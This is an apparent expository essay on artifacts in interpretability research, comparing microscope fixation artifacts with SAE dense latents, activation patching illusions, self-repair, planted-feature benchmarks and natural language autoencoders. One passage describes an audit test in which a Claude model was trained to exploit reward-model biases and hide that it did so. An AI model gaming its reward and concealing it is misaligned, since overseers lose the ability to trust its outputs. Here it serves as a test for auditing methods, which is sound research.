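To test their model, Irgen-Gioro and colleagues measured how long single molecules stay in a droplet. The TAF15 fragment with HaloTag, which lost droplets when fixed, stayed for about 10 seconds, while the version joined to FTH1, which did not change, stayed for about 64 seconds. The model predicts such a difference, but this one may be too small to explain the results. Suppose that half the protein starts in droplets and that fixing takes 50 seconds on average inside them and a third as long outside. The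 formula then puts 28 percent of the HaloTag version and 37 percent of the FTH1 version in droplets after fixing, so the FTH1 version should still have lost a good deal. Nobody had measured the fixing rates, k₃ and k₄, separately, and they may differ between the two proteins.

Adding glycine, which competes for the fixative, reversed the effect on the DsRed2 version. Small droplets disappeared and large ones turned into rings. This suggests that reaction rates matter, although glycine had already doubled the share of protein in droplets from 18 to 36 percent before fixation.

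Researchers can record a neural network's activations without changing them, so they always have the equivalent of the live image. To learn what the network uses, however, they have to remove or replace activations and run the later layers on values that the earlier layers did not produce. This is closer to fixing a cell, because it changes the specimen.

### Two suspected artifacts that came from the network

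An intervention can show that a suspected artifact is not one. SAE latents are supposed to respond to few inputs, but some respond to 10 to 50 percent of all tokens. Many researchers suspected that these dense latents were by-products of training, and some had added penalties to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They set the activations to zero along the directions of all of an SAE's dense latents, then trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had them too.

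When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents and trained a second SAE, it had almost no dense latents. For comparison, they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents and trained a third SAE, which still had many dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

The comparison rules out the possibility that removing any set of directions would have had this effect. It would be a better control if the two sets had also accounted for equal shares of the variation, since dense latents probably account for more. The test also cannot show that each dense latent matches one feature. In the earlier example, an SAE learns a latent halfway between features A and B because the two usually occur together. If a researcher removes that halfway direction, the activation for A and B together becomes zero, and a new SAE has no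 reason to learn the combined latent. The combined latent would therefore pass the test even though the network uses A and B separately. Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may span the right directions without lining up with them.

The design of the SAEs does add to the number of dense latents. Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. The SAEs do not allow negative activations, so they need two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

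Sun and colleagues also studied what dense latents do. Some lie mostly along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. These directions can still matter because the model rescales each activation to a standard size before its final step. A large component along them shrinks the part that affects the prediction, which makes the model less certain. Suppose the part that affects the prediction has length 3 and the ignored part, perpendicular to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 reduces the useful part to 0.6. Without the ignored part, it would be 1. If the model favours one token over another with 77 percent probability when the ignored part is present, it would do so with 88 percent probability without it.

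To test this, they removed the information along each such latent's direction and measured the change in entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Some of the latents changed entropy far more than a control group of 50 random latents did, so the effect is specific to certain directions. When they repeated the removal with the rescaling factor held at its original value, the effect shrank considerably, which shows that it acts largely through that factor. Other latents in the tested group had a negligible effect, though, and Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of all dense latents.

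Vision transformers provide an older case. Their attention maps, which show how strongly the network draws on each image patch's token, often had bright speckles in empty areas such as the sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced the speckles to a few tokens with unusually large activations. Using probes, they found that these tokens held less information than others about their own patch and more about the whole image. The network apparently reuses tokens from uninformative patches as working space. When the researchers trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belonged to no patch, the speckles disappeared.

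Retraining produces a different network, so it is somewhat indirect evidence about the original. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues studied networks that were already trained and found a small set of neurons that create the large activations. By changing where these neurons were active, they moved the large values into an extra token, which cleaned up the map without retraining. The speckles are therefore real events in the network, but they don't show that the network had found something interesting in the sky.

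### A patch that opens its own route

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations during a run, usually with values from a run on another input. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" but inserts one component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model outputs "Paris", the component seems to encode the landmark's location. Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, because a feature may occupy only part of it.

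Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong, using a network with one input x and three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, and the signal passes through h₃. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect it but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5.

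| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch changes the output as much as the one on h₃. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along the halfway direction because h₁ differs by 4. The patch adds this difference along the same direction, which raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2. The change in h₁ doesn't affect the output, but h₂ takes a value it never has in a normal run, and the output rises by 4. A researcher who saw only the output could conclude that the input travels through h₁ and h₂. Patching both in full shows that this is wrong, because replacing more of the component has less effect.

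Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word, relying partly on the order of the names. The researchers trained a direction in one block of neurons in layer 8 so that patching it from a sentence with the names reversed would make the model predict "John". They trained another direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name. At 100 percent the preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

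| What they patched | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the block of neurons, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect anything by itself. Such parts are easy to find there because the next set of weights reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the result. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later layer. Makelov and colleagues therefore tested which part has no effect on three important attention heads, which are parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

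They also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. Patching therefore failed this blank control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions similar failures of causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler program.

The same mechanism may explain why other researchers could replace a fact by changing a layer's weights even when the model did not seem to store the fact there. Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits with changes along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that does not affect the output of later weights, the success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success.

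### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train their directions. Their main argument is that good explanations also fail the test. In the toy network, both sides accept the direction of h₃ as genuine. Removing the part of it that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction appears to fail.

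This result depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. Its length is only 0.45, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the failure worse, but patching with the rescaled vector gives an output of 5. The halfway direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The toy network has only one output, so whatever remains of either direction lies on the same line. The example is therefore too small for the test to distinguish a genuine direction from an illusory one, which weakens the objection but doesn't support the test.

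They object to the GPT-2 result because the patch in the block of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that a percentage fall in preference can mislead, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 already counts as about 50 percent. That is true, but GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7 percent from there would leave it at about 6 to 1, a substantial change for one component even though the answer stays the same.

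Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the experiments with facts, because Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way might only force one particular answer.

The two groups agree on most of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and found that patching changed the answer about 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent in the block of neurons. The remaining dispute is partly about what a successful patch should show. The halfway direction controls the toy network's output, so finding it reveals a way to steer the network. It is an artifact only if someone presents it as the route the signal normally takes. Similarly, a droplet that forms during fixing is a real cluster of protein that was absent from the living cell.

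### Activations outside their natural range

The halfway patch worked by giving h₂ a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions commonly do this. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues tested three common methods, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and each produced activations measurably different from natural ones.

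This can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the difference. Another of their examples shows how it can mislead. One unit in a small network computes

u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and a positive total score from all units means class A. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The unit is zero for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

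Both B activations now give the answer A. One does so through a unit that natural A activations also use. The other becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u = 0.5, so its answer changes only because a normally inactive unit has become active. A success rate of 100 percent would not show this difference. Averages of natural activations can also be misleading. The average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network gives it a score of zero, the same as for B.

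Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty during training that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a small artificial task, this cut the difference between the two from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and alignments with smaller differences tended to work better on new classes. They acknowledge that patched activations closer to the natural range may still activate hidden units.

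The range of natural activations may also be curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares two ways of changing what a language model predicts next in a series of numbers. Moving the activation in a straight line produced predictions unlike the intended ones, while moving it along a curve fitted through natural activations kept the predictions much closer.

Later layers may partly undo an unnatural change. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with the same average and correlations as natural ones. Natural activations usually grew a little as they passed through a group of layers, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layers, this difference alone distinguished the two with a score of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. After more layers, the artificial activations began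 to behave like natural ones. An intervention that seems to have little effect may therefore have made a change that later layers corrected.

### Removing information from a network that compensates

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a property that a probe can read by removing that property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction the probe used, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could find the property. They then measured how much worse the language model became at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much the model depended on that property.

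If the removal damages the model more than the random removal does, the model probably depends on something in those directions. If the removal does no damage, the conclusion is less clear, because other parts of the network may do the same job. In the "either" network described earlier, for example, the output falls only when both pixels are missing.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. The study removed the five strongest induction heads from several language models by replacing their output with its average. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it, which helps a model continue repeated text. This eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the gain from repetition. The smallest losses were in larger models, 4.7 percent in GPT-2-medium and 3.6 percent in GPT-2-large, but they don't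 show that induction heads hardly matter in those models.

Some of this is redundancy, with several heads doing the same work all along. In other cases, later components change what they do when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. For example, GPT-2 Small has backup heads that start to supply the name in the sentence about Mary and John when the usual heads are removed.

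*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that much apparent self-repair occurs without any component taking over the work of the one removed. Suppose that a head adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later component always subtracts half of whatever the head adds, leaving a score of 2. Without the head, both contributions are zero, so the score falls by only 2, although the head had contributed 4. The later component has merely stopped subtracting 2, but the result looks as if the network had repaired half the damage.

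A real backup can produce the same change. Suppose the head adds 4 and the backup adds nothing until the head is removed, when it starts to add 2. The score again falls by 2. The later component's contribution rises by 2 in both cases, from 0 to 2 here and from −2 to 0 in the earlier case. The two cases differ in the component's contribution before the removal, which researchers can read without intervening. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that earlier studies found backup components by removing something first and then looking for what changed, and this procedure would find both kinds of component.

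Both seem to occur in the same network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one after another. As the heads were removed, the backup response grew, and the components that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so. A narrower intervention removed the heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads responded to this, but the backup heads hardly did, so losing that direct input cannot be what activates the backup heads. The narrower intervention thus separated effects that full removal had combined.

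### Choosing what to compare with

An intervention becomes informative when researchers compare it with one that disturbs the network about as much but lacks the property they care about. How to match the disturbance depends on the claim. Sun and colleagues, for example, matched the number of directions, but when an intervention adds something to the activations, the size of the addition needs to match too.

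*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards a certain behaviour. The vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally, so the study compared them with other vectors of the same size. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544, but a vector made for a different task had an effect of 0.665, so the intended vector's success was not evidence that its direction was special. In a Llama model, the other vectors had little effect or a negative one, so the direction did matter there. But at the size of natural changes, steering had almost no effect in either model, so even the Llama result does not show that steering recreates what the model normally does.

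A comparison at natural size is better still when it uses the same kind of patch where it should not work. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations at one position in the text and recovered 24.3 percent of a model's stated confidence. The same patch one position later recovered −1.4 percent, although by the study's measure the activations had changed equally little at both positions.

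That measure was cosine similarity, which stayed above 0.99. By itself, a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that a patch is natural. Suppose all activations share a component of length 100, while their component along the relevant direction varies between −1 and 1. Patching the latter from 1 to 5 takes it far outside its range, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.999. Checking the range along the patched direction would reveal the problem. The result at the neighbouring position is more convincing because it tests the effect itself.

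To test a claim about the route a signal takes, researchers need to block or enlarge that route. Sun and colleagues blocked one by freezing the rescaling, and Makelov and colleagues enlarged theirs by patching the whole block of neurons. To test a claim that a component does not matter, removing a second component as well is more useful, because a component whose removal has no effect by itself may turn out to be important once another is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing one component and measuring how much more the others matter without it.

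Sometimes no good comparison exists. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identified a group of 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B, out of 1,024, whose removal destroyed 97.1 percent of the gain from repetition. Removing 443 of the other heads destroyed only 2.9 percent, which makes the group look highly specific. But those heads were distributed differently across the layers. Removing a control set with the same number of heads in each layer as the group destroyed 90.5 percent, nearly as much as removing the group. That set had to include 222 heads from the group, because the group contained more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. Neither comparison can separate the effect of removing these particular heads from the effect of damaging these particular layers. For smaller groups, researchers can match both the number of heads and their layers without overlap.

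## Tests on specimens whose contents are known

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty about what a specimen contains by making it themselves. Microscopists have done this with tiny metal grids. *Microscopes*, a chapter of the 1983 book by Hacking that contains the argument from coincidence, describes how manufacturers make them. They draw a large grid in ink with a letter in the corner of each square, shrink it photographically, and deposit metal on the result. The disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the same lines and letters. Hacking thinks nobody can seriously doubt that the disc has this pattern, because people made it that way and a dozen unrelated physical processes produce the same image of it.

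Hacking used the grid to argue against philosophers who doubt that microscopes show real things. It is a strong argument for that purpose, but weaker evidence that a microscope shows a cell correctly. A grid is flat metal with sharp edges and needs no fixing, drying or staining, so it tests the instrument but not the preparation. The electron microscopes that showed mesosomes would presumably have shown a grid correctly too. Failing the grid test tells us more about how a microscope will show cells than passing it does, because a microscope that blurs the letters on a grid will also blur parts of a cell that are just as small and have less contrast.

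### Planted features

The SAE equivalent of a grid is a set of artificial activations. Researchers choose the feature directions, sum a random few to make each activation, and train an SAE on the set. They can then check whether its latents point in the directions they chose.

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, although nobody would know the right numbers for a real network. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps 20 on average, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka also trains smaller parts of the dictionary to work by themselves.

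| SAE type | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much more common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |

When the features were equally common, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for other solutions. When the frequencies were uneven, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, so this score did not show that TopK had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

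### How the wrong directions can reconstruct well

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the dictionary consists of 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the planted ones. In 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.1 in size with a given activation. But the SAE can choose which latents to use, and the best 20 out of 3,200 have an average similarity of about 0.28. Adding up these 20 directions, each of length 1, gives

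along the activation: 20 × 0.28 = 5.6

across it: √20 × 0.96 ≈ 4.3

The parts along the activation all add up, while the parts across it point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. After rescaling, the sum explains

5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 0.63

of the activation's squared length. A dictionary that had learned nothing could therefore explain about 63 percent of the variance, which makes 67 percent much less impressive.

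Some features are much more common than others, which adds to the problem. In the second set of data, the most common features were active on about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. The most common 8 percent of features accounted for roughly 55 percent of all activity. An SAE that learns only those can reconstruct about half of the variation, and missing any one rare feature hardly affects its average error.

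Random directions work even better if the SAE picks them one at a time, each to fit whatever the earlier ones left over, as Matching Pursuit SAEs do. By similar arithmetic, 20 directions chosen this way would explain roughly 90 percent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested Matching Pursuit SAEs on a larger set of artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of these features tend to occur together, and some specific features occur only when a more general one does. The Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved and their recovery of the features got worse. This fits the explanation, because random directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions.

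No SAE recovered the features perfectly. The best latents, from Matryoshka SAEs, detected their features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information was available to a linear method. Chanin has also used this data to test benchmarks on a perfect SAE built from the planted directions and several deliberately damaged ones. A benchmark meant to measure recovery should rank the perfect SAE first.

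Knowing the contents doesn't settle which SAE design is best. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four types on SynthSAEBench. With 100 active latents, TopK's average similarity to the planted features was 0.825 and Matryoshka's was 0.375, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best at recovering features, but they hadn't tested ordinary TopK. The two groups also measured recovery differently and trained their SAEs with different settings.

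### When training does not reach the predicted solution

Planted features can also show whether training produces the artifacts that theory predicts. A penalty on total strength favours a combined latent when one feature never occurs without another, as with "lion" and its first letter. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for this merging with 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying the share of features that depended on another, the strength of the penalty and the size of the dictionary.

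None of 200 SAEs merged a pair, and none recovered all 256 features. Full recovery required a separate latent for each feature, with a similarity of at least 0.95. Together, the SAEs made only 215 of 51,200 possible matches. They still reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.1% of the activations' squared length or less.

These SAEs were not very sparse. On average, an input contained at most 8 active features but activated at least 75 latents. With more active latents than dimensions, almost any well-spread set of directions can reconstruct an activation. The latent count includes extremely weak activity, so it may overstate how many latents contributed substantially.

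Doubling the training time at one setting made almost no difference. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with a faster and more common procedure. None of them recovered all the features either, although 1,100 could not have, because they had only 128 latents. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents helped more than anything else in the main experiment, but it raised the share of matched features only from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

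The study covers one basic SAE design and one random set of directions, but it still gives reason for caution about predicting artifacts from the loss formula, as in the earlier examples of combined latents. The formula shows which solution has the lowest loss, but training may settle on a different one.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Artificial activations are not the result of any computation, so they cannot test methods that trace how a network works. To test those methods, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. They can write the weights by hand, as Makelov and colleagues did for their network with three hidden values. Readers can tell that the halfway patch was misleading only because they can see from the weights that the signal normally passed through h₃.

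Compilers make this possible for longer programs. Tracr, from Google DeepMind, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler normally gives each variable its own dimensions, which makes the network an unusually clean specimen. A method that works well on such a network could still fail on one with overlapping features, the kind SAEs are designed for.

Researchers can instead train a network to use a known mechanism. Yona and Greenfeld's training on paired photographs determined which part of the image mattered, but not how the network used it. To control that as well, researchers can swap activations between inputs during training and penalise the network whenever its output differs from what the intended program would give. InterpBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention as a related benchmark for finding circuits, contains transformers trained this way. Their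 weights look more like those of ordinary networks, though people still chose the algorithms.

Researchers can also plant a fact or goal in an ordinary language model and ask someone else to find it. This procedure leaves most of the network as normal training made it and has become a common test for methods that describe activations in words.

### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method of this kind from Anthropic. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training tries to reduce

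‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, after which the copies explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

As with an SAE, good reconstruction does not guarantee a correct description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can identify an activation and still give the wrong explanation of what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" whenever the activation represented anger. The reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's text, so it would learn to turn "Tuesday" back into the activation for anger, and the reconstruction error would be small. The early training on summaries makes such a crude mistake unlikely, but a subtler one could survive.

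Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information is probably in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording. These tests wouldn't expose the mistake in the example, however, because a reconstructor that can process French would identify anger from "mardi" just as well as from "Tuesday".

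They also found many false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. These checks cover only claims about the input text, which people can verify by reading it, so they do not show how often claims about the model's reasoning are true.

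Editing a description gives more direct evidence about the model. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description indicated that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The added vector had to be about half as long as the activation to eliminate "rabbit", so this intervention may push the network outside its natural range. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

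### What the describing model already knows

A correct description may still come from the describing model's own knowledge, as Anthropic's test with a planted goal illustrates. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

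Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had another language model investigate. With the verbalizer's descriptions, this investigator could discover that the model under investigation had learned about reward-model biases, even without seeing any of that model's training data. SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the invented study too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and interpret the result as drawing out what the model had already learned.

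Whether this knowledge came from the activation or from the copy matters little to an auditor who only wants to find out what the model knows, but it does matter for a claim that the model was thinking about the study when it added the chocolate. One result suggests that the activations contributed. A verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Both verbalizers had started with the same knowledge, so the difference probably reflects what the two layers contain, although chance differences in training could also have contributed.

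In a cleaner test, the model that writes the descriptions (the verbalizer) has never learned the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with twelve models trained to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. The verbalizers were trained only with the original models, before anyone added a secret word. Their descriptions still contained the right word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

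These verbalizers could not have learned the secret word in advance, but they might have inferred it from the nearby text. For example, a description of something cold and white that falls in winter suggests snow. The paper discusses this problem as text inversion, in which the describing model reconstructs the nearby text instead of reporting anything further about the model being described. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered whole prompts from activations, which suggests that text inversion is hard to rule out.

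The natural comparison is with a model that reads the text but not the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) made this comparison and found that, for some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what a model could get from the input. Such tasks cannot show that a method reads anything beyond the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise expect a language model given the full text to do well on their standard tests, so they use those tests only to compare verbalizers with each other.

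Another solution is to describe an activation that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of three words to make one that should represent a fourth, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". The verbalizer could still get from "woman" to "queen" by association, so the study also had the verbalizer describe the third word's activation alone, and checked whether the target word appeared only when the description also mentioned one of the original words. Both controls indicated that the target came from the combined activation. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to directions in the activations, at least for simple relations between words.

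In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that reconstruction. Anyone can inspect the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. This approach recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. It makes invented details easier to catch, but it mainly tests what the activation preserves of the input, which may differ from what the network does with it.

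*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead checks descriptions claim by claim, training a new linear probe to test whether the activation contains the content of each claim. This is stricter than checking whether the activation can be roughly reconstructed from the whole description. However, probes can detect information that the network never uses.

### How far planted results carry over

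The main objection to these tests is that planted structure may be unlike the structure that training produces. Microscopists once had a similar argument. In the 1870s Ernst Abbe worked out how a microscope forms an image by studying very regular objects, including artificial gratings of evenly spaced lines, and applied the result to specimens in general. Hacking quotes an objection from a standard American textbook of 1916, that ordinary microscopy "never involves the conditions realized in these experiments". Abbe was right, but much the same passage was still in the textbook in 1941. An objection to an artificial test object therefore has to identify a difference from real specimens that would change the result.

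Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed for activations that are sums of fixed directions, and the artificial activations have exactly this form. An SAE that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue similarly that their features are independent of one another, and that more realistic features would only be harder to recover.

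This reply assumes that the artificial data are easier in every important way, which may not be true. Korznikov and colleagues' data had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while SynthSAEBench has one for about every 23. Nobody knows the figure for a real language model. If a real model has fewer active features per dimension than the artificial data, an SAE might fail the test and still work on the model. The failures on SynthSAEBench are therefore a stronger reason to doubt SAEs than the more dramatic failures in 100 dimensions.

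Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that their benchmark reproduces several patterns found in real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well in both settings despite poor reconstruction. This makes the benchmark more credible, but they accept that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include in a benchmark.

Success on planted data is less informative. TopK recovered the planted features almost perfectly, but its recovery fell by more than half when the features' frequencies varied. On real activations from Gemma, it had no clear advantage over versions with frozen random parts. Korznikov and colleagues call its earlier success an artifact of the simplified setup.

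Planting a word or goal in a real language model avoids some of these problems, since the rest of the network is ordinary. But the extra training concentrates on one theme, so the planted word or goal may leave a clearer trace than something the model learned gradually from varied text. A method that finds the planted goal could still miss one that developed by itself.

In one of Anthropic's cases, nobody had planted the problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five examples, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is a single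 case, and the researchers chose which cases to present, but the training data confirmed their suspicion independently of the descriptions, much as biochemistry confirmed the ribosome.

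## Where the comparison with microscopy fails

A fixative changes the cell before anyone looks at it, whereas most interpretability methods analyze activations from an unaltered network. Their artifacts come from the analysis. Patching is an exception, but the mesosome is a rather loose model for artifacts of probes, attribution maps and SAEs. Two cases in which the analysis produced the finding are closer models.

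### Einstein from noise

To work out a protein's shape with cryo-electron microscopy, biologists take many pictures of frozen copies of it. Each picture is so noisy that the protein barely shows. Software aligns the pictures with a reference image, called a template, and averages them to cancel out the noise. If the pictures contain only noise, the average resembles the template when it should be blank. Researchers call this "Einstein from noise", after a demonstration that used a photograph of Albert Einstein as the template.

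An example with two pixels shows why. Suppose the template is bright on the left and dark on the right, and each picture is two independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Lining up a picture means swapping its pixels whenever the right one is larger. The left pixel is then always the larger of the two numbers and averages 0.56, while the right pixel averages −0.56. Taking more pictures only makes this false pattern more precise. The left pixel comes out at 0.56 ± 0.08 with 100 pictures and 0.56 ± 0.01 with 10,000.

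*Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) analyses the general case. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. The phases largely determine where outlines and edges appear. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, the phases of the average converge to those of the template as the number of pictures M grows, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The strengths need not converge to the template's, so the average can look like Einstein without being an exact copy.

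For very large pictures, and a template whose waves are fairly even in strength, the strengths converge too, apart from a common scale. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the template has length 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), the average approaches the template multiplied by

σ √(2 ln d)

where d is the number of pixels. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, this is about 4.3σ. The noise in a single picture has a length of about 100σ, which would hide a pattern of that size completely. Averaging 10,000 pictures reduces the noise to about σ, and the false Einstein is then more than four times as long as the noise around it.

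With other kinds of noise the phases may not converge, but Balanov and colleagues prove that the average of many pictures is still positively correlated with the template. A faint real signal may not help much either. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) studied a related alignment problem and found that, for a sufficiently rich template, a weak signal of strength η changes the expected result only by order η². Halving the signal therefore reduces its effect to about a quarter.

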